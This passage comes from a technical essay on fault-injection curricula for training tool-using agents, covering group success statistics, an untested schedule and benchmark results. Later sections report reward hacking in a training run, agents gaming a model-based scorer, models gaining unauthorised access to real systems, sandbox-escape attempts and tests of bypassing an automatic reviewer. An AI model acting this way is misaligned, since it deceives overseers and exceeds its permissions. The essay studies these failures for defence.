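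| Success rate under faults | Group of 6 | Group of 16 | Group of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% | 53% | 19% | 3% |
| 20% | 26% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 2% | almost none | almost none |

The same figures apply to groups in which every rollout succeeds, with the success and failure rates swapped. At a 95% success rate, every rollout succeeds in 74% of groups of six, and the agent learns nothing from those groups.

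If a schedule begins with few perturbed rollouts, its groups are smallest when the faults are new. This does little harm while the faults are mild, but running a small share of rollouts with very severe faults would mostly waste computation.

Learning also becomes erratic before it stops. If only one rollout in a group of n succeeds, its advantage is √(n − 1), which is 2.2 in a group of six and 5.6 in a group of 32. When half the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of 1. So one lucky success can get more than five times that weight, and training reinforces everything in it, including its mistakes.

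The average success rate can hide this. Suppose that under faults an agent succeeds in 95% of its attempts at half the tasks and 5% of its attempts at the other half. Its average is 50%, but in about 74% of groups of six attempts, every attempt gets the same reward and the agent learns nothing. If it had a 50% chance on every task, this would happen in only 3% of groups. A team should therefore count the groups with identical rewards instead of relying on the average.

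Running the same tasks without faults shows whether the faults are to blame. If those rollouts fail too, the tasks are too hard, and milder faults will not help much. Wu and colleagues trained a 3B model on separate sets of 1,000 travel requests. It completed 45.3% of test tasks after training on easy requests, 25.9% after hard ones, and 49.9% after a mixture. It also met all the common-sense requirements less often after hard requests than after easy ones (48.4% compared with 79.7%). The researchers attribute the collapse after training on hard requests to how rarely rollouts succeeded.

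Partial credit is another remedy because it lets failed rollouts receive different rewards. Wu and colleagues trained a 3B model with partial credit first and all-or-nothing scoring later, and it reached 49.9% success, compared with 46.6% for all-or-nothing scoring throughout. For a 7B model, partial credit throughout gave the best travel results, but the model's average accuracy on seven question-answering tests fell from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7% after it. With tool faults, partial credit could also reward an agent for taking recovery steps without finishing the task.

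### An untested schedule

The following schedule applies these ideas to one kind of fault, a tool call that returns an error but would succeed if the agent repeated it. Nobody has tested the schedule, and its thresholds are illustrative. It assumes 20 tool calls per rollout, a success rate of about 60%, and batches like those in NoisyAgent's main setup, which have 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each, or 2,048 rollouts per batch.

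| Level | Fault rate per call | Rollouts with at least one fault | Average number of faults in those rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 5% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 10% | 88% | 2.3 |

At level 1, 82% of the rollouts meant to be perturbed contain no fault. If each rollout with a fault had a 20-point lower chance of success, the measured gap would be only 3.6 points. That is below NoisyAgent's five-point threshold, so the software would make the faults harder even though the agent handles them badly. To prevent this, the software can draw the faults for all 20 calls before the rollout starts and draw again if there are none. With this change, moving from level 1 to level 2 raises the average number of faults from 1.1 to 1.6, a much smaller step than one would expect from the per-call rates.

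The schedule has five rules:

1. **Start:** keep every rollout clean until the agent succeeds in at least 40% of them.
2. **Share:** then perturb 16 of the 64 rollouts for each task, beginning at level 1.
3. **Widening rule:** every five batches, calculate the robustness gap over those batches. Move up a level if it is below three points and clean success is still at least 40%.
4. **Back-off rule:** move down a level if, over five batches, more than a quarter of the perturbed groups fail completely. Count only tasks that the agent completes in at least a quarter of its clean rollouts, and ignore the first five batches after a move up.
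5. **Recheck:** above level 1, use an earlier level for six of the 32 tasks in each batch. If the gap on those tasks exceeds ten points over five batches, give that level more tasks.

The widening rule uses five batches because one is too small to measure the gap between perturbed and clean rollouts precisely. If 10% of a batch is perturbed, the software compares about 205 perturbed rollouts with 1,843 clean ones, and the gap has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points. The margin falls to 4.9 points with 25% perturbed and to 4.2 at NoisyAgent's 50% cap. Using five batches with 25% perturbed reduces it to 2.2 points. The table compares the chance of moving up under this rule with the chance under a five-point threshold applied to one batch.

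| True gap | One batch, 10% perturbed, threshold of 5 points | Five batches, 25% perturbed, threshold of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 80% | 81% |
| 5 points | 50% | 4% |
| 7 points | 29% | under 0.1% |
| 10 points | 8% | almost none |

On a single check, the two rules are about equally likely to approve an agent with a two-point gap, but the one-batch rule makes far more mistakes. It also allows more frequent checks, and each check is another chance for a mistake. If the software checked after every batch, an agent with a true gap of seven points would have an 82% chance of moving up within five batches.

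These calculations treat rollouts as independent, but all the rollouts in a batch come from 32 tasks, and a fault may affect some tasks much more than others. The margin for tasks in general is therefore probably wider. The agent also changes during the five batches. If it is improving quickly, the average gap will be larger than its current gap, and the schedule will raise the fault level a little late.

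Teams that train on several kinds of fault at once need more batches for each decision. If four kinds shared the same 25% of rollouts equally, each would need about 16 batches to reach the accuracy that one kind alone reaches in five. In a run of 100 steps, the length NoisyAgent used, a team would do better to introduce the kinds one or two at a time.

Mistakenly raising the fault level wastes some computation and useful practice, but the back-off rule can usually correct the mistake. The schedule therefore requires only one good result over five batches before raising the level. Engineers experimenting on paying customers would have reason to require more evidence.

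The back-off rule ignores the first five batches because, as Chen and colleagues report, performance may fall slightly when moderate faults first appear, and the agent then adapts. In a group of 16, the quarter in the rule corresponds to a success rate of about 8% if the tasks are equally hard. The level stays the same between that rate and a three-point gap, and this range is wide enough that chance alone will rarely move the level up and down repeatedly. If the agent passes level 2 again but still fails at level 3, the step between them is probably too large, and the team could add a level at 7%.

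The recheck tests whether the agent has forgotten how to handle faults from an earlier level. Over five batches, it compares 480 perturbed rollouts at that level with 1,440 clean ones, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the agent has forgotten how to handle single errors, it needs more practice with them, but the team has no reason to remove harder faults that the agent can still learn from. The earlier levels need their own tasks because, in a group that mixed levels, some rollouts would get credit just for facing easier faults.

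### Faults that could not have mattered

Ensuring that a fault occurs is not enough, because the agent may not need the affected information. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 1,191 runs with five agents. It injected a fault into a task only after the same agent had completed the task without it.

In one of their faults, an airline's tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves it as it was. The agent can discover the error by reading the reservation again. In 141 runs with this fault, agents relied on the false report 101 times, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. The 101 runs divide as follows:

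| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before relying on the report | 17 |
| After relying on it | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Only 17 of the 101 failures therefore show an agent ignoring evidence it had already seen. In the other 84, the agent relied on the report without checking first. Agents that don't check need tasks that reward checking, while agents that see contradictory evidence and still rely on the report need practice in resolving contradictions. The agents also differed greatly. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation before using the report in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30 runs and relied on the report every time.

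Another fault changed the option recorded for an item in a shop order. In five of 96 runs with this fault, the agent never used the affected information. If such a run succeeds, it makes the robustness gap look smaller even though it gives no evidence of how the agent handles the fault.

A perturbed rollout should count towards the widening rule only if the fault reaches the agent, the task requires the affected information, and the agent has a way to discover the error. The team should check the last two conditions before training. He and colleagues do this by finding, for each case, a permitted series of actions that reveals the contradiction before the agent has to use the information. If the software threw out rollouts afterwards because the agent had never seen the evidence, it would remove the 57 runs above, which are the failures that practice in checking could correct.

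The team also has to decide what counts as recovery. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the evidence too late, it no longer endorsed the false report at the end. A score based only on the agent's final position would count nearly all of these runs as recoveries, even though the customer had already received false information. He et al. distinguish between preventing an error, revising a belief, and repairing the consequences, and the team needs to specify which of these a reward for recovery requires.

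Automatic scoring makes these distinctions only roughly. In 45 of 88 runs, the best method He and colleagues tested found the exact step at which an agent first relied on the fault. A team that uses a language model as judge should compare a sample of the model's decisions with those of human reviewers before using the model's decisions to raise the fault level.

### Halting the run

Lowering the fault level helps only if the agent can still do ordinary tasks. To check this, a team could pause weight updates after every five batches and run 1,600 attempts without injected faults on a fixed set of tasks, which would add about 16% to the number of rollouts. The team would halt training if the success rate fell more than five percentage points below the result from when the fault level was last raised. Chance would rarely cause a drop that large, because the difference between two such tests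 has a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

But a run can go wrong while its scores rise. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in a training run for its Mythos Preview model. Reward hacking means earning rewards without doing the intended task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding too many caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved three days earlier, which had not learned this behaviour, and changed the environments before continuing.

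Faults give agents new ways to cheat like this. In NoisyAgent's training, a language model scores each rollout, so an agent might be able to close the robustness gap by writing a convincing account of a refund that never went through. Neither the gap nor the clean success rate would reveal the problem. To catch it, people need to read some of the successful rollouts as well as the failed ones, and compare them with what changed in the database.

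Restarting from a saved copy helps only after somebody has fixed the cause. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each fixed environment had to pass review before training could use it again. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Software that injects faults needs the same review, because an error in it could make thousands of good tasks impossible.

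### The world outside the training environment

Restoring a saved copy of an agent removes what it has learned since that copy was saved, but doesn't undo what it did to real systems. That harm can continue after the run ends, just as some service failures continue after their trigger is gone. The outer blast radius of training is therefore every system the agent can reach beyond its simulated tools.

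In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The incidents happened in evaluations, but both companies also paused some reinforcement learning. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

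OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for that company's pause. One was the incident itself, and the other was early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the highest level of cyberattack capability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI restarted its work in stages:

1. Immediately after the incident, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work separately before allowing it to resume.
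2. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened their environments and extended monitoring.
3. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to test the safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported on 18 August that the largest runs were still waiting.
4. On 28 August it restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

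OpenAI's approach resembles the staged widening of a chaos experiment more closely than NoisyAgent's curriculum does. OpenAI used small runs to gather evidence before scaling up training that could cause harm if the safeguards failed.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed with the new classifier in place. Some environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an improved classifier. These are the companies' own accounts, and they do not give the test results a run had to achieve before restarting.

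OpenAI also describes a rule for when to pause. If its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Netflix's automatic stop ends an experiment only on evidence of harm, whereas OpenAI's teams need evidence of safety to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

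Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent with access to real systems. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. At NoisyAgent's pace, one training step takes 43 to 72 minutes. The people who halt a run therefore also need software that can block a single tool call immediately.

The choice of faults also affects this outer risk. Anthropic warns outside evaluators that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete the task and may go beyond what the test allows. A permanent tool outage creates the same situation. LongCat's rule that every task must remain solvable was meant to protect learning, but it also gives the agent less reason to try forbidden methods.

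To test the effects of flawed training, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found open to exploitation. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete its task. The original model and several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The environments were not fault curricula, so the result doesn't show that ordinary timeouts are dangerous. It does suggest that a fault schedule that rewards cheating could teach an agent to misbehave in ways that go beyond getting round one broken tool.

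In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a security exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution. A team that trains agents under faults could run a similar test, with every tool simulated, before each increase in fault level, and stop training if the agent tries to leave the environment. Lowering the fault level instead would be the wrong response, because the agent would keep both the tendency and its access.

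An agent should usually retry after a temporary error, but a permission denial may be intentional. OpenAI tests what a model does after an automatic reviewer rejects one of its actions. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weak setting to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer in this test. When training injects permission errors, rewards should follow the same pattern, so an agent gets no credit for completing a task by changing permissions it was not authorised to change.
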